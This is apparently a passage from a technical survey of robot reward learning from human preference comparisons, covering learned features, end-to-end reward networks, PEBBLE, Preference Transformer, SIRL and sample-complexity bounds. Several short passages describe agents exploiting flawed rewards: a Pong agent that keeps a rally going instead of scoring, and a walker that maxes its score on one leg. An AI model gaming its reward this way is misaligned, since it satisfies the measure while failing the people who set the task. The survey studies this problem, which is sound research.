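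Changing the person's starting position caused the same problem as the eager driver's speed. Some people who kept the robot away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Other people chose routes without regard to the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence again. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) suggests another way to avoid such coincidences. The person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only the moved object can explain the change.

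For pushes, the robot needs an estimate within moments. Bobu and colleagues compare the push u with u\*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a constant for the penalty on effort. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it a little. If height is the robot's only feature, the push looks like a very inefficient way to lower the cup, so β is low. The robot then scales down its update according to how likely the known features are to explain the push.

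In a study with 12 other people, this reduced regret (the gap between the features of the robot's behaviour and those of the intended behaviour) when the robot lacked the relevant feature, but made no significant difference when the robot had it. Participants also reported less unintended learning. The robot stopped drawing wrong conclusions about the table, but it still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

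A low β is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the model of how people make mistakes is wrong. Flexible models make detection harder, because some reward will nearly always fit a few demonstrations. β would not help with the lane-swapping question above, because when ψ is zero, the model predicts 50% for every β and w. Counting answers would reveal the problem, since 73 out of 100 is far from 50%, but somebody would have to ask the question many times despite its score of zero.

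A poorly taught feature is easier to find than a missing one. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, reasoning that people keep a feature steady if they are optimising it. The robot then names the feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. This check only works on features the robot can already compute.

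### Four handcrafted features and one learned one

Katz and colleagues try to supply the missing feature. They keep the four handcrafted features and add a fifth, computed by a neural network from the state x at each time step:

r(x) = w_hc · φ_hc(x) + w_nn φ_nn(x)

The first term is the weighted sum of the handcrafted features, and the second is the learned feature times its own weight. The network has one hidden layer and four inputs: the car's position across the road, its straight-line distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. A tanh function keeps the network's output between −1 and 1, so that its scale is similar to that of the handcrafted features. The researchers also tried more than one learned feature, but the extra ones were redundant.

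The program trains the network on the same comparisons it uses for the weights. It adds up the reward over each trajectory, converts the difference into a probability P(A) with the Bradley-Terry model, and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one question this is

−[z log P(A) + (1 − z) log(1 − P(A))]

where z is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. (The formula printed in the paper has the wrong signs.) If the person chose A, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11, a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.3. A pair with equal handcrafted features is no longer useless, because the network can lower its loss by finding something else that differs between the two trajectories.

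Katz and colleagues recruited 15 people with driving licences and asked each of them 100 actively chosen questions. For each question, the program picked two weight vectors that were both plausible and far apart, planned a good trajectory for each, and showed the person both trajectories. The researchers used this method instead of information gain, which had produced a comparison between a trajectory in which the car repeatedly crashed into the other car and one in which it left the road and reversed. Such a comparison can still help estimate four fixed weights, but a network trained on it would learn mostly about crashing and reversing.

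The first 70 answers trained the network and the other 30 served as a validation set. The weights on the handcrafted features started from the values already learned from the questions, and the program updated them only once every 20 passes through the data. It repeated the training 40 times for each person and kept the five networks that best predicted the 30 validation answers. Everyone then answered the same 75 test questions.

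The mixed reward predicted the test answers better than the handcrafted one for 14 of the 15 participants, with gains of 2% to 21%. The exception was user 3, who had the highest handcrafted accuracy, and the smallest gains also tended to go to people whose answers the handcrafted features already predicted well. With 75 questions, a 2% gain is only one or two answers, which is weak evidence of improvement for any one person. But if the extra feature made no difference, at least 14 of 15 participants would show gains by chance only about once in 2,000 times.

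It's less clear how much of the gain came from the new feature. Training also adjusted the four old weights, and the study doesn't report how much that alone would have helped. The test questions, like the training questions, came from planning with random handcrafted weights, so both sets covered much the same kind of driving.

### What the network learned

The network often learned new versions of features the designer had already included. For user 1, its output peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and fell quickly on either side. The handcrafted heading feature, sin θ, falls much more gently and penalises driving backwards more than driving sideways. User 1's network also gave low values to positions near the other car or off the road, and its highest values to positions just to the left of the other car. Katz and colleagues interpreted this as the user wanting to keep up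 with traffic. Most people's networks combined speed, heading and collision avoidance.

This suggests that some of the designer's mistakes were in the shape of the formulas rather than in the list of features. Adding the learned feature also makes the weights harder to interpret. For some users, the learned feature favoured turning right, and the weight on the handcrafted heading feature was large enough to cancel this out. The four labelled weights alone would therefore be misleading about how much those users cared about heading.

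Katz and colleagues then searched 10,000 candidate trajectories for the one with the highest reward for each person. With only the handcrafted features, these optimal trajectories were almost identical, except that user 13's car began by reversing because that user had chosen many trajectories that drove backwards. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues had also found that their participants ended up with similar reward functions.

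With the mixed features, the trajectories varied from person to person. All of them stayed on the road and avoided collisions except user 3's, and user 3 was the person who least needed a learned feature.

The variety is encouraging, but the study doesn't report whether people preferred their own trajectory to someone else's. Networks trained from different random starting points can also disagree, so some of the variety may come from those starting points rather than from the drivers.

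### What the extra feature couldn't do

The network's second input is the distance between the cars, √(Δx² + Δy²), which is the same whether the other car is in front or behind, so a map of user 1's learned feature was symmetrical front to back. For the eager and patient drivers, the network could at best learn a side effect, such as the car that passes ahead driving fast while still in the middle lane. That might predict answers about lane swaps, but it would give the wrong result on other roads.

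To break the symmetry, the researchers added a fifth input, the gap along the road divided by the difference in speed. This made it clear that user 1 preferred to be in front, though the change didn't have the same effect for everyone. The new input is an odd choice, because its sign shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and shows which car is ahead only if you also know which is faster. It is also undefined when the speeds are equal. The signed gap itself would have been simpler. In either case, a designer had to notice what was missing and add it, which the learned feature was meant to make unnecessary.

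A second limitation is that the program chose all 100 questions using the handcrafted features before training the network. The two trajectories in each question were good plans under different handcrafted weights, so they differed mainly in ways the designer had thought of. Any difference in who passed ahead was due to chance. For future work, Katz and colleagues proposed alternating between learning the feature and asking questions.

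Simulations suggest that this could waste much of the benefit of active learning. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people making comparisons such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They included people whose judgements didn't fit the model, some of whom used different features from the ones it had. When the mismatch was large, actively chosen questions did no better than random ones, but active learning could still help when the model was approximately right. Their setting is far from driving, but the same problem applies because a program with the wrong features also miscalculates which questions are informative.

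### Later hybrids

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot treats a β below a threshold as a sign that a feature is missing. It then asks the person to teach it that feature directly and adds a neural version to the handcrafted set. This teaching requires a different kind of input from comparisons.

The closest successor to the Katz study is probably Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*. They start with a prior reward r₀, which can be a handcrafted formula, code from a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. A neural network then learns a correction from preferences:

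r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

Here s is the state and a is the action. Since the correction r′ takes the whole state as input, it can depend on which car is in front without anyone having to specify that feature in advance.

In two simulated robot-arm tasks, training on the prior alone never exceeded 60% success, while training on the combined reward reached 100%. It reached 100% even when the researchers reversed the sign of the prior, because the network learned that lower prior values went with better behaviour. The prior also helped when 10% of the answers were wrong. On a button-pressing task with that error rate, a handcrafted prior plus a correction succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 16% for a method that learned the whole reward from preferences.

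The standard set-up used 5,000 answers per robot-arm task, far more than the driving study, and most came from a synthetic labeller, a program that answers from a known reward. In one test, Cao and colleagues had five volunteers answer 400 questions about opening a window, and learning was again faster with the combined reward. However, the screen also showed the volunteers a total reward for each segment as a rough guide, so their answers may not have reflected only their own judgement.

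A language model can supply a missing feature with far less data. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) show the model a person's demonstration and the robot's current best trajectory, and ask what feature explains the difference. The model names one and writes code to compute it. The robot then refits its weights and repeats the process if its behaviour still doesn't match the demonstration.

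The researchers tested this method, ALGAE, on four preferences in a simulated coffee-carrying task, scoring the worst trajectory 0 and the best 1. When the goal moved, ALGAE scored between 0.66 and 0.90. Learning from the full state scored between 0.35 and 0.40, about the same as picking trajectories at random. The experiments used the true features to decide when to stop adding new ones, which a real robot couldn't do.

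ALGAE only adds features, so its list can fill up with features that are too narrow or no longer relevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a person's correction in ordinary language to add, broaden or remove features. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it might add a feature for distance to the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove a feature about a bowl. On seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. ALGAE matched it when the only problem was a missing feature, but scored 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden an existing one. Twelve people who corrected a simulated arm also rated FLEX higher for understanding what they meant.

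The patient driver could describe the missing feature in a few words, such as "let the other car go first." But they would have to know that this is what bothers them, which a comparison doesn't require. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and the paper acknowledges that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The user study didn't test such preferences, because the researchers told participants what to prefer. FLEX uses a correction only to decide which features matter, so "stay even further away" has no direct effect on the weights.

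## Learning the whole reward with a neural network

When a network takes the full state as input, nobody has to name the missing feature. The simulator's eight state numbers include both cars' positions along the road, so a network that scores each step from them can learn that the eager driver likes to be in front when the cars cross. The lane-swap question, which gave no information under the handcrafted features, then becomes useful for learning the reward.

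The strongest argument for end-to-end reward learning is that the designer doesn't have to foresee what a person will care about or get the form of the reward formula right. The person only has to recognise better behaviour when they see it. The method also doesn't depend on what the inputs mean, so it can start from a robot's joint angles or the pixels on a screen. Its main drawback is the number of answers it needs from the person.

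### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this idea to simulated robots and Atari video games, which were much harder than the tasks in earlier work on human feedback. Their program trains a policy, which is a network that chooses the agent's actions, and a second network that estimates the reward r̂(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Three processes run at the same time:

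1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the estimated reward.
2. The program cuts segments from this experience and shows them to a person in pairs, as video clips lasting one to two seconds.
3. The program refits the reward network to the person's answers.

The person can pick either clip, call a tie, or say they can't tell. The program counts a tie as half an answer for each clip and throws away the pairs the person couldn't judge.

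To predict an answer, the program adds up the estimated rewards over the steps of each segment and compares the totals:

P(A) = exp(Σ r̂(A)) / (exp(Σ r̂(A)) + exp(Σ r̂(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a sum of network outputs in place of w · φ. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss that Katz and colleagues later used, except that Christiano and colleagues assume people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9 P(A) + 0.05. Since this never falls below 5%, one mistaken click adds at most 3.0 to the loss, however confident the network was.

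The program trains three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averages their rescaled outputs. To choose questions, it draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the three networks' predictions vary most. If the networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that A is preferred, the variance is 0.11. If all three give 0.5, as they must for two identical clips, the variance is zero. Christiano and colleagues call this selection method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made performance worse.

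Alternating between questions and training was important. For the robots, a quarter of the questions came from an untrained policy, and the rest arrived during training at a falling rate, so they covered behaviour the agent had just discovered. When the researchers collected all the answers at the beginning instead, the reward network captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

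The clips are a by-product of training, so producing a question takes almost no extra time. The 2017 method met two of the three requirements that Bıyık and Sadigh set out a year later, because it learns the features along with everything else and generates questions quickly. It needs many questions, however, so it did not meet the third.

### What the first results showed

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 answers per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were usually between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones. The Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human answers per game, the agent still failed to get past the first level of Qbert. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human answers did better than the one trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking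 a car.

The robot results are weaker evidence for the end-to-end approach than they look. The people comparing clips were mostly contractors, and they worked from instructions on which clip to prefer. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, they had to choose the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and use height to break ties. These experiments therefore mainly tested whether a network could recover a rule that was already written down. A simpler model would also have been enough, as Christiano and colleagues point out in a footnote, because all the true rewards for these robots are quadratic in the inputs. For a robot whose state is 17 numbers, a quadratic reward is a linear reward with 170 features.

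The behaviours that had no existing reward function are more persuasive. The researchers taught the Hopper to do backflips with 900 answers, and a two-legged "cheetah" to move forward on one leg with 800. With about 1,300 answers, they taught the Enduro car to stay level with the other cars. Our four driving features left out relative position, but the network learned this preference from pixels. The agent sometimes made mistakes when the background changed. For all three behaviours, the researchers answered the questions themselves and judged the results by watching.

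### What PEBBLE changed

Four years later, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the summed rewards and the loss function but changed how the agent gathers and uses its experience.

At the start of training, a policy acts more or less at random, and a person has little reason to prefer one clip of a robot twitching on the floor to another. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before it asks anything. During this phase the agent's reward for reaching a state s is

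log ‖s − sₖ‖

where sₖ is the k-th nearest of the states it has already visited. An agent that keeps returning to the same few positions earns little, so it learns to move in varied ways, and the first questions show the person behaviours that really differ.

The second change is to reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen on-policy algorithms, which learn from fresh experience and then discard it. These work well with a changing reward but need a lot of experience. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm, which stores every step and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date when the reward network changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each refit. In a test on a four-legged robot with 1,400 answers, this relabelling improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further.

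On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic answers did as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee, Smith and Abbeel also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with more answers than PEBBLE, this version didn't match the same on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase helped it on two of the three tasks, so some of PEBBLE's advantage comes from asking about better clips.

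The researchers then answered questions themselves. They taught the Hopper a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017. They also found a handcrafted reward that left something out. On a standard walking benchmark, an agent trained on the official reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. After 200 human answers, the agent walked on both legs. Nobody had to write a formula for a natural gait, but a person did have to notice that moving on one leg looked wrong.

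### When a sum of steps is not enough

Both methods give each step a reward that depends only on the current state and action (or the last four frames, in the Atari games) and then add up the rewards. Some preferences can't be expressed this way, however large the network is.

Suppose a driver wants the car to sound its horn exactly once while overtaking, either early or late. Let e be the reward for an early beep and l the reward for a late one. One beep is better than none, so e and l must both be positive. Two beeps are worse than one, so e + l must be less than e, which makes l negative. No per-step reward can satisfy both conditions, because the state doesn't record whether the horn has already sounded.

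Recording in the state whether the horn has sounded would solve this, but a designer would again have to foresee the problem. The ball tosser's maximum altitude raises the same difficulty, because a single state doesn't show how high the ball went earlier. By contrast, the state does show which car passes ahead of the other, because it includes both cars' positions at the moment they cross.

The alternative is to score the sequence as a whole. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replace the plain sum with a weighted one:

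Σ wₜ r̂ₜ

The reward r̂ₜ at step t can depend on everything in the segment up to that point, so a second beep can score differently from the first. The weight wₜ depends on the entire segment, and the weights add up to 1. The weights are meant to reflect that people judging a clip give some moments more importance than others, such as when a robot falls over. In a maze task, the learned weights spiked at events such as the robot turning towards the goal or flipping onto its back.

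Kim and colleagues answered the questions themselves and trained agents on stored data from standard benchmarks. In four maze tasks, the average score was 49 with their model and 20 with a per-step reward, compared with 59 for the true reward. On locomotion tasks, their model and the true reward both scored 84, while the per-step reward scored 62. On robot arm tasks, the success rates were nearly equal, at 75% with their model and 73% with the per-step reward. They also used 300 answers to teach the Hopper a double backflip, which an agent with a per-step reward failed to learn. The backflip poses the same difficulty as the horn problem, because the reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already made.

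It's less clear that the gains in the mazes came from people judging whole sequences. The model also did well when the answers came from a program that added up per-step rewards, where a plain sum would have been exactly right. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history produces a reward that is easier to learn from. During policy training, the agent receives only r̂ₜ at each step, without the weights, so it maximises a different quantity from the one that predicted people's answers.

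Even when a sum can express the preference, it may not show which steps deserve the credit. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that many different per-step scores add up to the same total. Suppose the eager driver's clips are worth one extra point when the car passes ahead. The network could put the whole point on the moment of crossing, spread it over ten steps, or put it on the stretch of road just before. All three fit the answers equally well, but the third would reward the car for being on that stretch whether or not it passes anyone. Clips that start and end in different places help distinguish these possibilities if there are enough of them.

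PAWS avoids the problem by using only the total score of each stored segment, A. It trains the policy to imitate the segment's actions with a weight proportional to exp(A/λ), where λ controls how strongly it favours the best segments. With λ = 1, a segment with a total of 1 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a total of −1. The drawback is that every action in a good segment gets the same weight, including any bad ones. Taranovic and colleagues report that PAWS consistently beat existing methods on simulated robot tasks.

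### How many answers these methods used

The table covers work from 2017 to 2023, so it is best read as history. A range covers different versions of a task or different budgets on the same task.

| Work | Task | Answers from people | Answers from a synthetic labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robots, each | 700 | 350–1,400 |
| | Atari games, each | 5,500 | up to 5,500 |
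| | Backflip | 900 | – |
| | Moving on one leg | 800 | – |
| | Staying level with other cars | about 1,300 | – |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Walking and running | – | 400–1,400 |
| | Closing a drawer, opening a window or door, pressing a button | – | 2,500–10,000 |
| | Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | – | 25,000–50,000 |
| | Backflip, swinging a pole | 50 each | – |
| | Waving a leg, walking on both legs | 200 each | – |
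| Kim and colleagues | Mazes | 100–1,000 | – |
| | Locomotion, robot arm | 100–500 | – |
| | Double backflip | 300 | – |

The numbers of answers used in these experiments are not directly comparable, so the backflip that people taught with 50 answers doesn't show that they teach a thousand times better than a program. The researchers chose behaviours that they could teach in an hour or less, and stopped when the result looked right. In the robot-arm tasks, the objects and goals moved between attempts, and performance was measured by how often the arm succeeded. Kim and colleagues' figures differ from the others because their agents learned from stored data and didn't have to discover good behaviour.

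Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, single out the 25,000 answers PEBBLE used to learn to open a drawer as impractical. At four seconds per answer, a typical speed for the contractors in 2017, one person would need about 28 hours to give them. Hejna and Sadigh pretrain the reward network on other tasks, which cuts the largest numbers of answers PEBBLE used by a factor of 20.

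Some recent work uses far fewer answers. Taranovic and colleagues report runs with 50, and they also collected 50 answers per task from each of ten people, which would make 500 per task if they pooled them. Fifty seems to be about the lowest number in recent work, and PEBBLE used the same number for a backflip in 2021, although the newer tests have measurable goals. Cao and colleagues used 400 human answers in 2025, on top of a prior reward. Using thousands of answers is still common. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses 2,000 synthetic answers, each with a reason, for each of three robot-arm training tasks.

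### How far to trust synthetic answers

Most of the large counts come from programs that never make a mistake. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests what happens when they do. Its synthetic labellers start from the true reward and add one human weakness at a time. One picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, and another answers with Bradley-Terry noise. A third is short-sighted and multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so in a 50-step clip the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last. A fourth skips pairs in which neither clip is any good, and a fifth calls a tie when the clips are close in reward.

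Ties and skipped questions did little harm, and they helped on the four-legged robot. Wrong answers often led to poor performance, both for PEBBLE and for the rebuilt 2017 method. Cao and colleagues' button-pressing test showed the same weakness. The budgets in B-Pref were substantial, at 500 to 2,000 answers for walking and 10,000 to 20,000 for the robot arm.

People differ from synthetic labellers in more ways than making random mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared their own answers with those of a synthetic labeller that added up the benchmark's reward, and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In one maze example, the person took account of the direction the robot was heading and the synthetic labeller didn't. The researchers conclude that tests with synthetic labellers can be misleading.

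The effect on the final behaviour varies by dataset. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one method with synthetic and human answers on seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with synthetic answers and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the differences were small, but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108 to 91, a much larger drop than the average.

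### What sixty answers can settle

These methods need so many answers because each answer carries at most one bit. After n answers there are at most 2ⁿ possible records of what the person said, so a program that learns only from that record can end up with at most 2ⁿ different rewards. To tell N rewards apart, it needs at least log₂ N answers, no matter how it chooses the questions.

For the car, the only unknown is the direction of a vector with four weights. The possible directions form the surface of a four-dimensional ball, which has an "area" of 2π², or about 19.7. A patch of radius 0.1 has an area of about 0.0042, so roughly 4,700 patches would fill the surface. Picking one of them takes about 12 bits, so even with perfect questions and a perfectly consistent person, it would take at least 12 answers. People in the 2018 study needed about 70, which isn't surprising, since people make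 mistakes and few questions split the remaining possibilities in half.

Now take a reward network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, the size that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots. Counting the weights and biases of each layer gives

(17 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 + 1) = 5,377 parameters

Learning just one bit about each parameter, such as its sign, would take at least 5,377 answers. PEBBLE's larger network, with three hidden layers of 256 units, would have about 136,000 parameters with the same inputs.

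Biyik and colleagues used sixty answers for most of their simulated tasks. Sixty answers can distinguish at most 2⁶⁰ rewards, or about 10¹⁸. If people answer wrongly as often as Christiano and colleagues assume, which is at least 5% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.71 bits, and sixty carry at most about 43. That is plenty for four weights but far too little to determine 5,377 parameters.

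The parameter count overstates the problem, partly because different settings can give the same reward, as when the units in a hidden layer are reordered. Each layer's units can be ordered in 64! ways, but ignoring the order in both layers saves only about 590 bits. More importantly, nobody needs to know every parameter. The reward only has to rank the behaviours the robot might choose, and many quite different networks could do that equally well.

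Something other than the answers must then determine which of those networks the program learns. One factor is the form of the model. Adding up one per-step function assumes that the same rule applies at every moment, so a single answer gives information about every step in both clips. Penalties on large weights favour smoother rewards, and PEBBLE's exploration limits the questions to things the robot can do. Fifty answers may be enough to pick out a backflip from the movements a Hopper has discovered, but in situations that no clip has shown, the reward depends on prior assumptions, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. Handcrafted features are also prior assumptions, but a designer can read them.

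### What the theorems guarantee

The counting argument gives a minimum. Theorems about sample complexity, the number of examples needed to learn something to a given accuracy, make the comparison more precise.

For a linear reward with Bradley-Terry answers, a standard statistical result called the Cramér-Rao bound limits how accurate the weights can be. It assumes that the true reward is linear in the d known features, that the program fixes the n questions in advance, and that its estimate of w is right on average. If no ψ is longer than L, the expected squared error of the estimate is at least

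4d² / (nL²)

This follows because one answer contributes P(1 − P)‖ψ‖² to the total information about the weights, and P(1 − P) is at most 1/4. With enough well-chosen questions, ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting comes close to the limit on accuracy set by the information in the answers.

The driving example from the beginning had ψ = (0, 2.5, 0, −5.0), which has a length of about 5.6. If every question had a ψ of that length, reducing the typical error in the whole vector to 0.1 would take at least 205 answers, and reducing it to 0.2 would take at least 51. With a good prior belief, fewer answers can be enough, because the estimate doesn't have to be right on average for every possible person.

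For a network, the same calculation works only near one setting of the parameters. Each answer gives information about one direction in parameter space, so 60 answers leave at least 5,317 of the 5,377 directions undetermined. The theorem then gives no finite bound on the error in the parameters. The robot may still behave well, because some of those directions may have no effect on its behaviour.

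A more general result applies to any finite set of N candidate rewards, linear or not. It assumes that one candidate is exactly right, that the person never makes a mistake, and that the program draws its questions at random from a fixed distribution. If

n ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all n answers will also predict at least a fraction 1 − ε of new answers correctly. The proof is short. A candidate that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time survives n random questions with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). Multiplying by N covers all the bad candidates at once.

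By the theorem, 115 answers are enough for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence when there are about 5,000 possible directions of the car's four weights. For the network with 5,377 parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, the figure is about 1.2 million. Yet Christiano and colleagues got good behaviour from networks of this size with 700 answers. The theorem's figure may not be necessary in practice because it allows for the worst network that fits the answers, whereas training tends to find a fairly smooth one. The guarantee also covers only new questions from the same distribution, and a policy in training keeps producing behaviour that earlier questions didn't include.

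Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, prove a result about behaviour instead. Their agent learns a model of its environment as well as a reward, and deliberately tries plans that look promising but uncertain. The theorem bounds its regret, which is the total reward it loses over N attempts at a task compared with the best possible policy. Regret grows no faster than

H³ √N (Γ_d^(3/2) + Γ_r^(3/2)) + e

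Here H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and e is the accumulated error in its estimates of long-term reward. Γ_d and Γ_r measure how much there is to learn about the environment and the reward from roughly N attempts. They grow slowly when the functions are smooth. If both grow more slowly than about the cube root of N, and e grows more slowly than N, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

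The reward can be any function in a broad class of smooth functions, which is far more general than a linear model. But the assumptions are strong. The agent's uncertainty must be well calibrated, its planner must always find the best plan, and both the reward and the environment must behave like functions that a Gaussian process can learn.

N also counts attempts at the task, not answers from a person, so the theorem can't be used to work out how many questions to ask. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee could make the role of preference learning more explicit, and that their program uses ensembles of neural networks where the theory uses Gaussian processes. With a synthetic labeller, the program averaged 76% success over training on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with about 61% for two earlier methods. These results are good evidence for the program, but the theorem doesn't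 explain them.

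## Asking people to teach the features first

An end-to-end reward network has to use the same answers to learn which features matter and how much each one matters. When the eager driver prefers the car that passes ahead, the answer doesn't show whether the reason was the car's position, its speed or the lane it ended up in. Some researchers think learning the features and learning their weights need different kinds of question. People would first teach the robot the features, then answer fewer preference queries to set the weights.

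### The case for separate questions

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, call this approach "divide and conquer". Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop, and the cup also happens to stay upright and the path to curve. A flexible model could explain the demonstration by any of these three features, but two would be spurious, meaning they accompany the person's behaviour without being the reason for it. A robot that already has a feature for distance to the laptop has far fewer explanations to choose from. Lessons about a feature can also include places the person wants the robot to avoid, whereas demonstrations show mostly good behaviour.

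A second argument is that the same features can matter even when the reward changes. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that brings someone coffee. On some days the person wants their favourite mug carried close to the table in case the robot drops it. On others, steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors, so the mug should stay well above the table. The reward differs between these days, but height above the table matters on both. Preferences about a single task can leave out features that the next task needs, so the researchers ask people about features using questions meant not to depend on the task.

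### Picking the two that are alike

In SIRL (similarity-based implicit representation learning), a person watches three trajectories and picks the two most similar. They don't have to name a feature or decide how similar two trajectories must be to count as alike.

A neural network φ turns each trajectory into an embedding of a few numbers. The distance between two trajectories is the squared distance between their embeddings:

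d(A, B) = ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²

If the person picks A and B and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

Each term is zero once the odd one out, C, is further away than the matching trajectory by at least a margin α. There are two terms because the person chose a pair, and C should be far from both members.

Suppose that in A and B our car passes ahead of the other car, but in different lanes and at different speeds. In C it follows almost the same path as B but passes behind. The person picks A and B. To keep the arithmetic short, let the embedding be a single number, with φ(A) = 0, φ(B) = 1 and φ(C) = 1.5, and let α = 1. The distances are d(A, B) = 1, d(A, C) = 2.25 and d(B, C) = 0.25, so the two terms are

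- max(1 − 2.25 + 1, 0) = 0
- max(1 − 0.25 + 1, 0) = 1.75

C is far enough from A but much too close to B. Training can reduce the loss by moving C away or by bringing A and B together. If φ(C) rises to 2.5, d(B, C) becomes 2.25, so both terms are zero and this triplet no longer affects training.

After learning from many triplets, the program freezes φ and trains a small reward network on top of it, using ordinary preference queries and the Bradley-Terry model. The eager and patient drivers disagree about whether passing ahead is good, but they should agree that A and B are alike. The program can therefore pool their similarity answers and learn a separate reward for each driver.

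This approach no longer has labelled weights. The loss depends only on distances, so rotating the whole embedding doesn't change the loss, and no single number in the embedding has to correspond to who passes ahead.

### Results with simulated people

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL on two simulated tasks. In the simpler one, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid containing two obstacles and a laptop. The input is 19 numbers, consisting of two coordinates for each of nine positions and the final angle of the cup. In the other task, a seven-jointed arm moves above a table near a laptop and a person. Each of 21 time steps has 97 numbers, for 2,037 inputs. In each task, only four features matter to the simulated person. For the arm, they are height above the table, whether the cup is upright, distance to the laptop and distance to the person.

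The researchers gave each method between 100 and 1,000 answers for learning an embedding. They then used each embedding to learn 20 new rewards, with 10 to 190 preference answers per reward. The alternatives to SIRL were:

- an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input
- an embedding learned from the preferences of one simulated person who weighs all four features equally
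- an embedding learned from the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards
- a random embedding, with no training before the preference answers for the new reward

With 1,000 answers, SIRL gave the most accurate rewards on both tasks, and a simple linear model could recover the four true features from its embedding better than from any other method's. With 100 answers, its rewards were already good on the grid but no better than chance on the arm. SIRL's frozen embedding for the arm contained almost nothing useful at that point, and the reward network couldn't make up for that. The researchers let training keep adjusting the other methods' embeddings because those methods worked better that way.

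The random embedding often did better than embeddings learned from other people's preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained embeddings had picked up features that merely correlated with the answers, which would be worse than starting with no features. This result is the paper's best evidence for separating the two kinds of question. However, the simulated person judged similarity by calculating the four true features and comparing distances, so the answers were free of preferences by design. Real people may not be able to keep their preferences out of their similarity judgments.

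### Results with real people

For the user study, the researchers removed the person from the arm's surroundings and kept two features, height above the table and distance to the laptop. They recruited ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, and told them about both features. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions, then was given a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should stay above, and answered 100 preference queries about it.

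All 1,000 similarity answers went into one shared embedding. For each person, the program trained a reward on 70 of their preference answers and tested it on the other 30. The true features were about twice as easy to predict from SIRL's embedding as from a random one. The learned rewards were also more accurate on average, but by a much smaller margin than in simulation (p = 0.025). The advantage remained when the program left out a person's own similarity answers and used only those of the other nine (p = 0.043), which supports pooling answers across people.

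Bobu and colleagues give several reasons for the smaller effect. The interface showed a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen, and some participants judged similarity differently depending on the viewing angle. Some also struggled when two trajectories matched on height and another two matched on distance to the laptop, because they had to decide which feature mattered more, which is close to stating a preference. The preference answers also contained mistakes, since replacing them with simulated ones slightly improved both methods.

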